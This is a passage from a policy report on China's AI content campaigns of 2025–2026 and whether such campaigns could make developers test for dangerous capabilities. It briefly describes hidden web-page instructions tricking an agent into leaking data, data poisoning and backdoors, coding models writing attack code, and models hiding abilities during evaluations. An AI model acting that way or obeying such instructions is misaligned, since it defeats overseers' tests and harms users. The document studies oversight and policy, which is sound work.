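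Renewed punishment does not necessarily show that a firm let its compliance system lapse, because a platform could keep every reviewer it hired in 2018 and still fall short of a broader definition of harmful content. In 2025 the authorities disciplined Weibo, Kuaishou and Xiaohongshu over content violations shortly before another campaign began, according to The Independent. These companies may have become careless, but the CAC had also widened its definition of harmful content. *Beijing's War on 'Negative Energy'* (Wang, 2025) describes a campaign that treated frustration about youth unemployment and social anxiety as a threat to national security.

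### Why platforms kept the capacity

Firms probably keep these systems mainly because of legal liability. The government can hold a company responsible for illegal posts even if it didn't know they were illegal, as Batke and Edelson explain. The government doesn't supply a complete list of banned words, so a company can't defend itself by showing that it followed one, and it has to employ people who can guess where the limits are. A single mistake can bring a severe penalty. After a letter calling on Xi Jinping to resign appeared on a news site in 2016, the authorities suspended the company that ran the site, according to the Open Technology Fund.

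Reviewers also have plenty of work between campaigns. A former Weibo employee quoted by China Digital Times said that orders came from many agencies and that even the Ministry of Agriculture could have posts removed. The CAC also checks platforms directly. In 2020 it hired a research institute to develop software that would post banned material on commercial platforms and test how they responded. If such checks run all year, a platform has little to gain by cutting its review staff between campaigns.

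Platforms have more reason to keep their compliance systems because they can use the same people and software for each new campaign. A reviewer hired to catch vulgar jokes can learn within days to look for rumors or pessimism, whereas a sulfur scrubber is no use against water pollution. Reviewers are also cheap. Full-time review jobs paid over 1,000 yuan less on average than similar jobs, and companies moved much of the work to inland provinces, apparently to lower labor costs.

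The platforms' experience therefore suggests that campaigns can leave permanent teams behind, but only in a field where firms face liability and inspection all year. Without those, the effects of the April 2018 action against ByteDance might have been as brief as the improvement in air quality during an inspection visit.

Firms that keep their compliance systems may not use them fully, because platforms make money from posts that attract attention, including some that the government wants removed. Miller (2018), in *The limits of commercialized censorship in China*, argues that much of the criticism on Chinese platforms survives because of this conflict of interest, and not because the government deliberately tolerates it or lacks the means to remove it. A platform that has learned which violations go unpunished may keep a capable review department and still let through posts that bring in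 users.

### Removing too much

The same uncertainty can make platforms too strict. Ruan and colleagues found that WeChat blocked neutral references to party policy, including keyword combinations taken from articles by the official news agency Xinhua. One concerned the Belt and Road Initiative, a flagship program of the government the filter was meant to protect. WeChat also blocked some Congress delegates' names, possibly by mistake, since it unblocked almost all of them within two days of the researchers finding them.

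Over-removal is hard to notice in a campaign's results because the total includes both wrongly and correctly deleted articles. China's filing standard for chatbots at least includes questions that a model should answer. A content campaign judged only by its deletions has no comparable check on over-removal, and an anxious company has reason to delete anything doubtful.

### Large companies and small ones

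A company with hundreds of millions of users can afford content review more easily than a smaller one. The Open Technology Fund calls review capacity a barrier to entry for platforms that depend on user posts, and a rule that is costly for newcomers can protect the companies it was meant to restrain. Smaller companies can buy help, since more than 3,000 staffing companies have recruited reviewers. The state's rules created this market, and People's Daily Online, a state-owned news company, also earns money in it by selling review services and training.

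More popular apps get more privacy scrutiny. The engineers interviewed by Jing and colleagues believed that app stores, like the government, concentrated on popular apps and checked ones like Meituan and Douyin by hand. Less popular apps usually got only an automated test, which can miss violations that appear after several steps inside the app. The engineers didn't work for the stores, so their account was partly an impression.

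Small companies get less attention but also less help. Officials held training sessions at some larger companies, while small ones often relied on advice from strangers in WeChat groups. Outside testing firms charge for every review. An engineer at a company with just over 20 employees had to study the privacy rules without legal support, but so did an engineer at a company with over 5,000.

Concentrating on popular apps makes sense for privacy because the harm grows with the number of users. It would work less well for dangerous AI capabilities, since a model with few users could still help one of them plan a serious attack.

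### From user posts to chatbots

Companies have already adapted these systems to AI. Batke and Edelson describe a separate program that checks a user's questions and the chatbot's answers during the conversation and ends the chat if it finds sensitive words. The software company Qihoo 360 also has people review chats and update the list of blocked words. ByteDance and Tencent could use reviewers and word lists from their social platforms, while DeepSeek and Moonshot AI had no large social platform to draw on.

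Knowing which political phrases to block doesn't make reviewers skilled at judging whether a model's answer about chemistry is dangerous. A model used in China also gives less censored answers when it runs on a server abroad without the separate filter, although developers train some restrictions into the model itself.

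## What the AI campaigns of 2025 and 2026 made developers do

The CAC has run two national campaigns against the misuse of AI as part of the Qinglang series, starting in April 2025 and April 2026. They mostly removed posts, accounts and small apps, but in 2026 the CAC also described changes at several frontier developers, including DeepSeek, Zhipu and MiniMax. Those descriptions are the most direct evidence of how a campaign affects such companies, but they are hard to check because they come from the regulator that ran the campaign.

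### The 2025 campaign

The CAC announced the first campaign on April 30, 2025, and planned to run it for three months. According to China IP Law Update's *China Launches Special Campaign* (2025), which translates much of the notice, the campaign had two phases.

The first phase concerned AI products and their suppliers. Regulators were to look for services that had skipped filing, apps that "undress" people in photographs or clone voices without consent, and sellers of such tools. They were also to look for training data from illegal sources, missing labels, and chatbots that gave medical or financial advice without special safeguards. The item on weak security came fairly close to general safety work, since it covered companies that had no way to recognize what a user was trying to do or didn't regularly assess their own security. But the CAC wanted protections in proportion to the size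 of the business rather than the capability of the model, so a small lab with a very capable model might have had less to do than a popular photo app.

The second phase dealt with how people used AI. The CAC listed rumors, fake news reports, sexual and violent images, impersonation, harm to minors, and running large numbers of fake accounts with software.

By June 20, regulators had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, removed over 960,000 pieces of content and shut about 3,700 accounts, according to Xinhua's *China has dealt with over 3,500 non-compliant AI products since April*. The CAC said it would build a technical monitoring system and standardize its penalties. It does not seem to have published national totals for the second phase.

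One city may account for most of the first-phase totals. TechNode reports that Shanghai's regulator, working through platforms such as Xiaohongshu and Bilibili, removed more than 820,000 posts and about 2,700 AI agents (in these reports, often chatbot characters that someone has set up on a platform). If the Shanghai and national figures cover the same weeks, Shanghai accounted for about 85 percent of the content and over three-quarters of the products. Shanghai's platforms are unlikely to have hosted that much of the country's harmful AI content, so other provinces probably did less or counted differently.

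Local regulators also penalized a few companies for breaking rules on filing and security:

- **Shanghai** penalized three services that had not met the registration requirements. At the time, 82 large models and 87 applications in the city had registered.
- **Zhejiang** ordered app stores to remove a face-swapping app that had not gone through a security assessment, according to The Next Web's *China launches months-long campaign against AI misuse targeting deepfakes, fraud, and disinformation* (2026).
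- **Guangdong** removed an app that produced indecent audio and text, and warned its operator. Inspectors who visited the company found that its review system was inadequate and that it had no cybersecurity management system, as MLex's *China's Guangdong province pulls AI app, tightens Internet enforcement in Q2* (2025) reports.

The Guangdong inspectors looked inside the company as well as at its output, but only after its app had already produced something offensive.

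### Penalties for missing labels between the campaigns

The CAC kept enforcing AI rules after the 2025 campaign ended. The labeling measures took effect that September, and by February 2026 regulators had penalized 13,421 accounts and removed more than 543,000 items, many of them unlabeled fabricated stories or impersonations, according to TechNode (2026). At the start of May, OECD's *China Removes 98,000 Accounts for Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (2026) put the number of accounts removed at over 98,000. The second campaign was then two days old, so regulators and platforms must have removed most of these accounts before it began.

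That is more accounts than the CAC reported for the whole 2026 campaign, so pressure over labels evidently continued between campaigns. The comparison is rough because the OECD's summary is machine-written and doesn't give the period covered, and because TechNode describes the February penalties as part of a separate campaign. The penalties applied to people who posted unlabeled videos, not to the companies whose models made them.

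### The 2026 campaign

The second campaign began on April 30, 2026, exactly a year after the first, and the CAC gave it four months. According to MLex's *China launches four-month crackdown targeting 'disorder' in AI applications* (2026), the first phase covered unfiled models, inadequate security review, unsafe training data, weak labeling and data poisoning, which means planting misleading or malicious material where a model will learn from it. The second phase covered much the same list of harmful content as in 2025.

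Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026) reports a new cultural target. The CAC wanted to stop people from using AI to distort classic literature, as in videos based on *Journey to the West*, and from flooding the internet with "digital swill", meaning low-grade material with muddled logic and harmful values. The same campaign also covered the security of training data.

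Regulators had more rules to enforce in the second campaign than in 2025. The Next Web concludes that the campaign had "substantially more legal teeth" because the labeling requirements were now in force and the measures on AI companions would take effect halfway through it, on July 15.

The CAC published its first-phase results on July 6, as 李 (2026) reports in *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作*. The second-phase results followed on September 2, in 新华网's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026).

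| | 2025, first phase | 2026, first phase | 2026, second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of report | June 20, 2025 | July 6, 2026 | September 2, 2026 |
| AI products, websites and apps | Over 3,500 | Over 14,000 | Over 2,400 |
| Items of content | Over 960,000 | Over 6 million | Over 5.61 million |
| Accounts | About 3,700 | Over 26,000 | Over 49,000 |
| AI goods taken off sale | Not given | Over 1,300 | Not given |
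| Open-source datasets removed | Not given | 9 | Not given |

Some Chinese coverage, including 羊城派's *网信办督促豆包、元宝、千问等大模型整改，AI乱象整治已清理违规信息561万余条* (2026), presents the 5.61 million items as the total since the campaign began. That can't be right, because the CAC had already reported more than 6 million in July. The September figures almost certainly cover only the second phase, so the campaign total would be about 11.6 million items and 75,000 accounts.

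The nine datasets are a tiny part of the results, but they are unusual because developers use them to build models, while almost everything else on the list is something the public sees. The CAC did not name the datasets or explain what was wrong with them. Removing a dataset from a website does not affect copies that developers have already downloaded.

### How the provinces differed

The CAC let local offices decide much of how they enforced the campaign. In the first phase, Beijing combined companies' own checks with regular patrols and technical screening. Jiangsu opened a special window where the public could report five kinds of violation, including data poisoning and missing labels. Guangdong relied more on pressure, sending people to supervise companies on site and summoning those that fell short.

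The regulator in Zhejiang, where Alibaba and DeepSeek have their headquarters, went further into the models. It organized corrections to companies' review systems and training data, including frequent regression tests, in which engineers rerun old test questions after each change to check that earlier fixes still work. In principle, these tests would reveal a lapse soon after it happened, much as the hourly monitors did at power plants, but only if they already covered the problem.

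By the second phase, Zhejiang was giving important platforms individual compliance advice under the slogan "one company, one policy". Guangdong held regular meetings with its main platforms and demanded corrections to particular apps. Shanghai told platforms to inspect themselves and published a "knowledge pack" to teach the public about AI risks. A developer's experience of the campaign could therefore depend a lot on where it was based.

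### What each developer changed

The changes the CAC reported fall into three groups. Content control keeps prohibited or unlabeled material away from the public. Misuse prevention stops users from getting help with real-world harm, such as a cyberattack. Model safety concerns the model itself, including whether someone has tampered with it and whether it behaves as its developer intended. The CAC does not sort the changes this way, so the classification below is a judgment based on brief descriptions.

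| Company or service | What the CAC reported | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (July) | Better matching of digital fingerprints and blocking of keywords | Content control |
| Zhipu (July) | A review model for several kinds of media, with cross-checks on conversations whose intent changes | Mainly content control, possibly some misuse prevention |
| MiniMax (July) | Blocking of attempts to write viruses and phishing software | Misuse prevention |
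| DeepSeek (July) | Detection of abnormal samples while collecting and preparing data | Model safety, in a narrow sense |
| Doubao, Yuanbao, Qwen and Ernie (September) | Stricter review of raw training text, tighter limits on output, fuller labeling | Content control |

Zhipu's change addresses a weakness of simple filters, which read each message separately and may miss a user who starts with harmless questions and turns to a forbidden request several messages later. Zhipu's system could also catch someone working step by step toward a dangerous recipe, but only if the company has taught it to look for that. The CAC complained in 2025 about companies that couldn't recognize a user's intent, so Zhipu may have been responding to pressure that began a year earlier.

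MiniMax's change is the only one in the July report that clearly concerns help with cyberattacks. (The CAC calls the company by its Chinese name, Xiyu; MLex's *China removes 14,000 illegal AI products in nationwide cleanup* (2026) calls it MiniMax.) The CAC doesn't say how often the blocking works, or whether it can stop a user who asks for a malicious program in harmless-looking pieces. If the blocking relies on a filter on MiniMax's own servers, it doesn't cover downloaded copies of its models.

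Whether DeepSeek's change counts as model safety work depends on what the CAC means by data poisoning. Screening for samples that would give a model a backdoor does count, because no filter on the finished chatbot would reliably remove one. But Jiangsu asked ordinary people to report data poisoning, and they have no way to see a backdoor in a training set. They are more likely to notice a chatbot repeating a false claim or an advertisement that someone planted online. If DeepSeek was mainly screening for that kind of material, its change is closer to content control. Bad data also makes models worse, which gives DeepSeek a commercial reason to screen for it, so the screening could easily outlast the campaign.

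The four services in the September report are chatbots from ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. Unlike a filter, reviewing their training text affects the model itself, and in Qwen's case the effects could carry over into versions that Alibaba releases for download. But the purpose was to keep illegal content from being generated and spread. The CAC's text lists only what the services did, but according to 羊城派, regulators urged them to carry out special self-inspections and get better at detecting content harmful to minors.

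None of the reported changes involves testing whether a model has dangerous capabilities, protecting its weights from theft, or checking whether it deceives its testers. Neither report mentions Moonshot AI, though this may mean little because the CAC introduces the July list as examples.

The CAC also doesn't say when any of the changes began. Some of the companies may have been planning them anyway, and a company that hears from its regulator during a campaign has good reason to describe existing work as a response. The reports establish at most that these companies had changes they could present to the regulator.

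Huawei added a special review to its app store of whether generative AI apps have filed and whether they label their output, which may be the change most likely to last. In September the CAC reported that Huawei, Xiaomi, OPPO and vivo had also set strict entry rules for app developers and were retesting apps already on sale. Like the stores' privacy checks, these checks could continue long after officials have turned to other matters. They check for a filing number and a label, though, and do not cover models that developers publish elsewhere.

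### What the totals measure

From the first phase of the 2025 campaign to the first phase of the 2026 campaign, the number of products regulators dealt with rose fourfold, and the number of items they removed rose more than sixfold. Part of the increase came from a longer reporting period, 67 days instead of 51. Per day, regulators dealt with about three times as many products and removed nearly five times as many items.

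This could mean that enforcement became stricter, that people were making much more AI content in 2026, or that software had become better at finding it. The CAC gives no estimate of how much illegal material existed before or after either campaign, so it's impossible to tell from the totals which explanation is right.

The product counts are also easy to misread. An agent that one user set up in a few minutes may count the same as an app with a million users. The second phase focused on content, and the CAC no longer listed agents in its total, so the drop from 14,000 products in July to 2,400 in September isn't evidence that products became safer. Local figures could help but are scarce. MLex's *China's financial hub details AI cleanup under Beijing's enforcement drive* calls one set of numbers from Shanghai "a rare glimpse" of how the campaign works.

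New rules make it even harder to say what the campaign achieved. Shortly before the companion-AI measures took effect, ByteDance and Alibaba withdrew user-made agents from Doubao and Qwen, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns*. This was probably among the changes that users of the two chatbots noticed most that summer. The withdrawals happened in the middle of the campaign, but the measures, which are permanent and had a fixed start date, explain them better. The CAC doesn't say whether its July total includes any agents that companies withdrew because of the measures.

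### Whom the regulators punished

Neither of the CAC's 2026 reports lists a frontier developer among the punished companies. Zhipu, MiniMax and DeepSeek appear only as good examples, as do the four large chatbots. Regulators may still have fined or suspended a frontier developer, since the CAC published only selected cases, and local offices may have issued warnings in private.

The September cases mostly involve accounts that posted content, such as faked disaster scenes, celebrities' faces on vulgar dances, or disturbing cartoons with children in them. The last group is four platforms whose chatbot characters produced pornographic or other harmful material. The CAC masked part of every name, so one platform appears as "N**t". This is gentler than the app-privacy campaigns, in which the ministry published full names.

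The CAC also said it would punish platforms that refused to correct violations, with penalties ranging from a warning or a fine to closure. A large developer that fixes a problem promptly may therefore never appear on a public list. Its absence could reflect good compliance or officials' reluctance to embarrass a national champion, and outsiders could not tell which from the list alone.

Frontier developers do get named over personal data. In May 2025, during the first AI campaign, a national cybersecurity center listed 35 apps, including Zhipu's chatbot Zhipu Qingyan and Moonshot AI's Kimi, for illegally collecting personal data, according to OECD's *35 AI Chat Apps, Including Zhipu Qingyan and Kimi* (2025). The violations involved taking more data than users had authorized or the service needed. Another agency handled them, so they are not results of the CAC's campaign, but they show that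 officials are willing to embarrass leading AI companies when a violation is easy to demonstrate.

The most severe known penalty threatens the founder of Alien Chat, a much smaller AI chat app. The founder is under criminal prosecution for pornographic content that the app generated, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026). Chambers also warns that unfiled services risk removal during enforcement sweeps, especially if they have many users or produce illegal content. Other founders will probably conclude that sexual content is the most dangerous chatbot output for the people who run the service.

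### The same targets a year later

Almost every target of the 2026 campaign had been on the CAC's list in 2025. The main additions were data poisoning and the distortion of classic literature. Of the repeated targets, the first phase covered filing, training data, security review and labels, and the second covered rumors, impersonation, vulgar content, fake accounts and harm to minors.

This could mean that companies had lapsed, which would support the fading view. But many of the 2026 offenders may have been new, because anyone can now build an AI app on top of somebody else's model, and the CAC may also have raised its standards. Neither of the CAC's 2026 reports separates repeat offenders from new ones. It could largely settle the question by publishing how many of the 14,000 products came from operators it had already dealt with in 2025.

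Developers can also plan around the repetition. Both campaigns began on April 30 and dealt with AI products first and content second, so a compliance manager could reasonably expect another in the spring of 2027. But two rounds are too few to establish a regularized campaign of the kind that Shen and colleagues studied, and a target's reappearance in the 2026 campaign doesn't prove that anyone checked the corrections made in 2025.

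### Since September 2026

Enforcement continued into the autumn after the second phase. In July the authorities had started a separate four-month campaign against AI content that harms minors, including "toxic animations" and unsuitable AI characters, according to OECD's *China Launches Crackdown on AI-Generated Harmful Content Targeting Minors* (2026). That campaign would have lasted until about November. A company with a popular chatbot therefore faced AI campaigns for about seven months of 2026, and label penalties before that. At least for content, companies now have little time to relax between campaigns.

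In late October, China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) reported that enforcement had intensified over the year and attributed this to the labeling requirements and new rules for particular sectors. Much less information is available about what the developers did next. The CAC ended its September report by promising to watch for new risks from AI-generated content, but it did not commit to rechecking Zhipu's review model, MiniMax's blocking or DeepSeek's data screening.

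## Would campaigns lead developers to test for dangerous capabilities?

No binding Chinese rule clearly requires dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could give serious help with cyberattacks or weapons, or act outside human control. A campaign to require them would therefore need a new rule first.

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) proposes a requirement that builds on filing. The regulator would approve a model only if it passed dangerous-capability evaluations and its developer kept a frontier safety policy. Such a policy lists dangerous levels of capability, the tests the developer will use to detect them, and the safeguards it will add at each level. At a minimum, the policy would have to cover several levels that the current model has not yet reached, so that the developer plans its safeguards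 early.

The February 2024 predecessor of China's filing standard instructed providers to pay close attention to long-term risks, including models that copy themselves, write malware or help make biological or chemical weapons. The current standard omits these risks.

### What inspectors would need

If the CAC adopted the proposal and enforced it through a campaign, its inspectors would first need a test with an agreed threshold. The most developed Chinese attempt at one is the framework that the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published in July 2025. It has "yellow lines", which are early warnings that call for more protection, and "red lines", beyond which a developer may have to restrict a model's development or release. A model crosses one of the red lines for biology if it makes harmful biological agents easier to acquire and spread. Somebody still has to decide which test score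 means that a model has crossed that line. California lets each developer set its own thresholds. If China did the same, inspectors could check only whether a company had kept to the limits it set for itself.

Official work on standards has mostly addressed risks other than dangerous capabilities. In July 2026 a research center under the industry ministry began recruiting companies to help build a new safety benchmark (Chen, 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*). It will cover content, values, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness, with 31 risks in five categories. The filing standard also lists 31 risks in five categories, so the benchmark may largely repeat it.

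TC260, the standards committee, gave the subject more weight in March 2026 by creating a working group on AI safety, WG9. Its chair is Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and its vice-chairs come from the national cybersecurity emergency center, the state think tank CAICT, a police research institute and a state center that evaluates information technology. The group thus includes both people who know how to test models and people from the security agencies. At the first meeting, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". But according to AI Safety in China, the priorities TC260 published days later were more ordinary: grading the risks of AI applications, assessing companies' security maturity, human-like services, agents, guardrails and data protection. China Briefing's *China's Draft AI Security Classification and Grading Standard* (2026) reports that the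 grading standard had reached a public draft by late July. Because the standard grades applications, it is of limited help with a model that nobody has yet built into a product.

Inspectors would also need access to the model before release. Filing gives them this access for public chatbots, but it is unclear whether it does so for weights that a company only posts for download.

Few people have the skills to judge the results. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both China and the United States, in which the people who can test frontier models have little power over them and the agencies with power can't test them. China's AI Safety and Development Association, which foreigners sometimes take for a government safety institute, is a network of existing institutions. Several of its members evaluate models, but the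 network itself does not. Chinese testers also seem to have worked less closely with developers than American testers have.

Testing whether a model can help with weapons raises a further problem, because the right answers are themselves dangerous. The US Energy Department's nuclear security agency has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a top-secret setting since April 2024. The Asia Society doubts that China's technical institutes have the links with biosecurity and police bodies needed for similar tests.

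Finally, inspectors would need authority over models that a company uses only internally, which the 2023 measures exempt. In an interview summarized in ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, the legal scholar Zhang Linghan says that Chinese rules do not require regular red-teaming and rely mainly on "the ethical conduct of frontier AI researchers and timely reporting to the government". Another legal scholar, Zhou Hui, wants the State Council to be able, under strict conditions, to suspend the development of extremely dangerous systems, but this is still only a proposal. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a digest of news reports, describes official plans for standards that would apply from the development stage, but gives no timetable.

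### What CAICT's tests have found

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which belongs to the industry ministry, is the closest thing China has to a national tester of AI models. Its first safety benchmark, in April 2024, covered subjects including a model's tendency to seek power and its hostility to humanity. The results it published for early 2025 covered only hallucination, meaning made-up answers, according to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*. Jeffrey Ding, the political scientist who writes the ChinAI newsletter, later corrected his conclusion that the benchmark was shrinking, because he had missed a detailed set of tests on coding models.

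For those tests, CAICT examined 15 open-source coding models in 2025: nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. It rated two of them high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable". Concordia AI reports some of the detailed results:

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Non-experts ask for attack code | Working code in 32.7% of attempts |
| The same task, looking at how usable the code was | 9.5% of outputs could do real harm without any changes |
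| Requests disguised with advanced techniques | Fewer than 40% refused |
| Requests to rewrite existing code for malicious purposes | 53.7% resisted |

This is evidence about misuse, and it is much closer to a dangerous-capability evaluation than anything in the filing tests. It also shows that a state body can test models from several leading developers at once. But the models were already public when CAICT examined them, and under current rules a high-risk rating from CAICT does not require a developer to fix or withdraw a model.

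CAICT also anonymizes most of the results it publishes. That probably makes companies more willing to take part, but it also means that customers usually can't avoid the worst models and that a developer with a bad result suffers little embarrassment. Public naming was one of the strongest sanctions in the app-privacy campaigns, so a campaign that kept CAICT's practice would lose much of its force.

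In February 2026 CAICT published a second version of its benchmark, which added tests for deception, loss of control, self-awareness and misuse in dangerous fields. The first results of the year covered agents that run on users' own devices. These agents seldom produced harmful content, but many could not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. This is roughly what one would expect after regulators spent years checking the industry's content, though other explanations are possible. The tests announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of the new benchmark, and *AI Safety in China* said it was unclear when CAICT would test the full range of frontier risks and publish the results.

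Companies choose whether to register for CAICT's 2026 round. The tests take place in June and July, and CAICT then issues certificates and publishes results. A company that expects to do badly can stay away. Compulsory tests would solve this problem but create others.

### How compulsory testing could go wrong

If every developer had to pass in June and July, each could prepare one version of its model for those months and give less attention to whatever it released in October. The research firm SemiAnalysis counted 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Many of these must be minor variants, but a yearly round of tests would still miss most of what the companies release. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* also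 reports that several people said American chip restrictions leave Chinese labs with fewer resources for testing. A lab short of computing power, with a deadline a few weeks away, would have good reason to choose whichever tests run fastest.

A developer could also tune the model to the test. A model may fail to explain how to make a pathogen because it lacks the knowledge, or because its developer has trained it to refuse. Training refusals is much quicker than removing knowledge, so a developer in a hurry will do that. The score then improves but the capability doesn't change, much as melamine raised the protein reading of watered-down milk. Testers need a version of the model without the refusals to measure the capability itself, and usually only the developer can supply one before release. A model might even hide its abilities without being told to, which TC260 now recognizes as a problem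 for safety evaluations.

A campaign could most easily change what companies publish. SemiAnalysis could match a published safety result to only 31 of the 857 releases, or 3.6 percent, and only nine of those results were available by the day of launch. It found no safety disclosure for 813 releases. Some companies may have tested in private. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and for skill in cyberattacks without publishing the results. A campaign could therefore raise the share of releases with published results from 3.6 percent to nearly 100 percent within a few months without leading to any new tests or safeguards.

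Safety policies can be empty too. By December 2025, eight of the twenty companies that had signed the Seoul commitments, including all three Chinese signatories, had not published the framework they promised. Companies may also change a published policy once it becomes inconvenient. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, citing collective action problems. Zhang and colleagues take this as a reason to put such policies into binding rules. Binding rules would make it harder for a company to abandon its policy, but the company could still set its thresholds so high that its models never reach them.

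Developers' reluctance to test for dangerous capabilities may be the most damaging of these distortions because it would be so hard to detect. An evaluation team might suspect that its model could help an amateur make a nerve agent. A thorough test might confirm this, creating a record that would delay the model's release and could be used against the company in the next crackdown. An easier test would produce a clean report without anyone having to lie. A campaign's harsher penalties increase the temptation to choose the easier test. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* warns that even in Europe, where reporting serious incidents is compulsory, gaps in the requirement could leave some incidents unreported.

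### The case for a campaign anyway

These distortions matter less if the alternative is almost no testing. The CAC could summon all the frontier developers to one meeting, and it already controls the filing numbers they need. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers could run the Shanghai AI Laboratory's existing frontier risk evaluations on each new frontier model and report the results. This crude minimum would at least show the government which models are the most capable of doing harm. Each developer's domestic rivals would also face the same delay from testing.

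OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, spread rapidly through Chinese companies and local governments in early 2026, and the response suggests how quickly the state can act. Many agencies rushed to respond, as they would in a campaign, though this was not formally one. The industry ministry's vulnerability database issued a warning on February 5. In mid-March the national cybersecurity emergency center warned that web pages could contain hidden instructions that trick the agent into leaking data, and a week later the Ministry of State Security published a guide to using it safely. Regulators restricted its use in state-owned companies and government agencies. TC260 drafted a practice guide, and the AI Industry Alliance began testing the cloud services that hosted the agent. *AI Safety in China* expects the episode to speed up permanent standards for agents considerably.

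But OpenClaw was an easy risk to notice. Officials could see it on their colleagues' computers, and it could delete people's emails. A model's ability to help with a biological weapon is not visible in this way, so a campaign would probably need a push from top leaders. There are some signs of such a push. In July 2026 Xi Jinping mentioned the danger of losing control of AI in a public speech. According to DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, this was his first known reference to loss of control as a risk specific to AI, though he may not have meant the same thing by it as AI safety researchers do.

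Evaluation results could also reach China's leaders faster than most bad news does. The Asia Society notes that Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, sits on the party commission above the CAC, and it expects the CAC's threat assessments to reach the leadership quickly. That helps only if the CAC has alarming results to report, which depends on developers having run honest tests.

Supporters can also argue that testing capacity would outlast the campaign. The app-privacy campaigns left behind a national testing platform, and evaluation software is at least as easy to reuse, though skilled staff are harder to keep. According to the Asia Society's conference report, Chinese labs generally treat safety as a compliance obligation rather than a research priority. Such labs would probably run tests the government required but would be unlikely to look for dangers those tests left out.

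### Open weights

Regulators cannot control weights that people have already downloaded. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) notes that once others have modified the files and passed them on, neither the developer nor the regulator can see where they went. Alibaba's Qwen models alone have more than 100,000 derivatives on Hugging Face, an American site for sharing models. A campaign that starts in April can therefore do very little about a model released in March, though it can improve models released later.

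It could still pressure Chinese cloud companies that host a dangerous model, as the AI Industry Alliance did with OpenClaw. This would affect customers who rent computing power in China, but not a foreign group with its own machines.

The state can prevent the harm only by testing before the weights are released, and the gap between a model's launch and the release of its weights may be a convenient time to do it. Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and uploaded the weights on July 27, so for 11 days people could use the model but not download it. Developers can also wait longer, as Z.ai did when it held back the weights of GLM-5.3 because of cybersecurity risks (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*). Eleven days is probably enough to run a prepared set of automated tests, but it is too short for a careful study of how much a model helps real people do something dangerous.

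Testers would also have to assume that attackers will remove an open model's safeguards. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* points out that no lab can enforce a guardrail after the download. A high refusal rate is therefore weak evidence that an open model is safe. Attackers may not need to remove Kimi K3's safeguards, since an American and British government analysis found that they did not prevent the model from attempting offensive cyber operations.

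Beijing could have stopped that release but did not. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, offers several explanations. One is that leading Chinese open models are thought to be about six months behind the best American ones, so officials may expect any new danger to appear in the United States first, leaving them time to react. Another is that attackers need skill and a lot of computing power as well as a model. An engineer at Zhipu similarly told Cheung and Wang that most people could not run the largest models on a scale that would threaten national security.

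Neither argument is a good reason to delay testing, though both are reasonable today. A six-month lead is useful only if the danger becomes apparent within that time and officials then act quickly. The weights will also still be available when computing power is cheaper and attackers are better at using them.

Chinese scholars have proposed ways to sort models before release. Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested three tiers at a Supreme People's Court roundtable in May 2026. Basic open-source technology would only require a filing, frontier technology would need a security assessment and face export controls, and technology at the core of national security would in principle stay closed. Huang Li proposed a list of models whose weights nobody may publish, such as those that could help someone work out how to synthesize a chemical weapon. Two scholars at Tongji University want a permanent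 center to assess the risks of open-source AI, with rules that depend on how capable a model is and how widely it could spread. The Commerce Ministry has already met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on the most advanced models.

All of these schemes require someone to measure what a model can do before assigning it to a tier. If the tests are weak, a dangerous model will end up permanently in the basic tier.

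### Other ways to enforce the duty

A compulsory evaluation doesn't have to depend on campaigns. Several other designs would each deal with a different weakness.

| Design | Problem it mainly addresses | Use for open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Unannounced tests with secret questions | Preparing for known dates and questions | Only before release |
| Evaluation before release | Finding the danger too late | High |
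| Protected incident reporting | Fear of recording bad findings | Indirect, by warning about the next model |
| Standing inspectors | Reports that change nothing | High, if they see models early |
| Exemption from campaigns for proven compliance | Punishing careful developers | None, if it also waives release tests |

For unannounced tests, keeping the questions secret probably matters more than keeping the date secret. A tester could publish half of a question bank and keep the other half private. If a model did much better on the published half, its developer had probably tuned it to those questions. Secret questions would also be easier than secret dates to reconcile with the State Council's demand that agencies publish their inspection plans, because a plan can announce the visit without revealing the questions.

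If developers must evaluate a model before releasing it, their desire to launch gives them a reason to finish the tests, whether or not a campaign is running. But a test just before launch comes too late for risks that arise while the company uses the model internally. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models addresses this by having developers test again at "trigger points", which can be based on the amount of computing power used in training or a change in who has access. China could do the same, though it would have to narrow the exemption for models that are not offered to the public.

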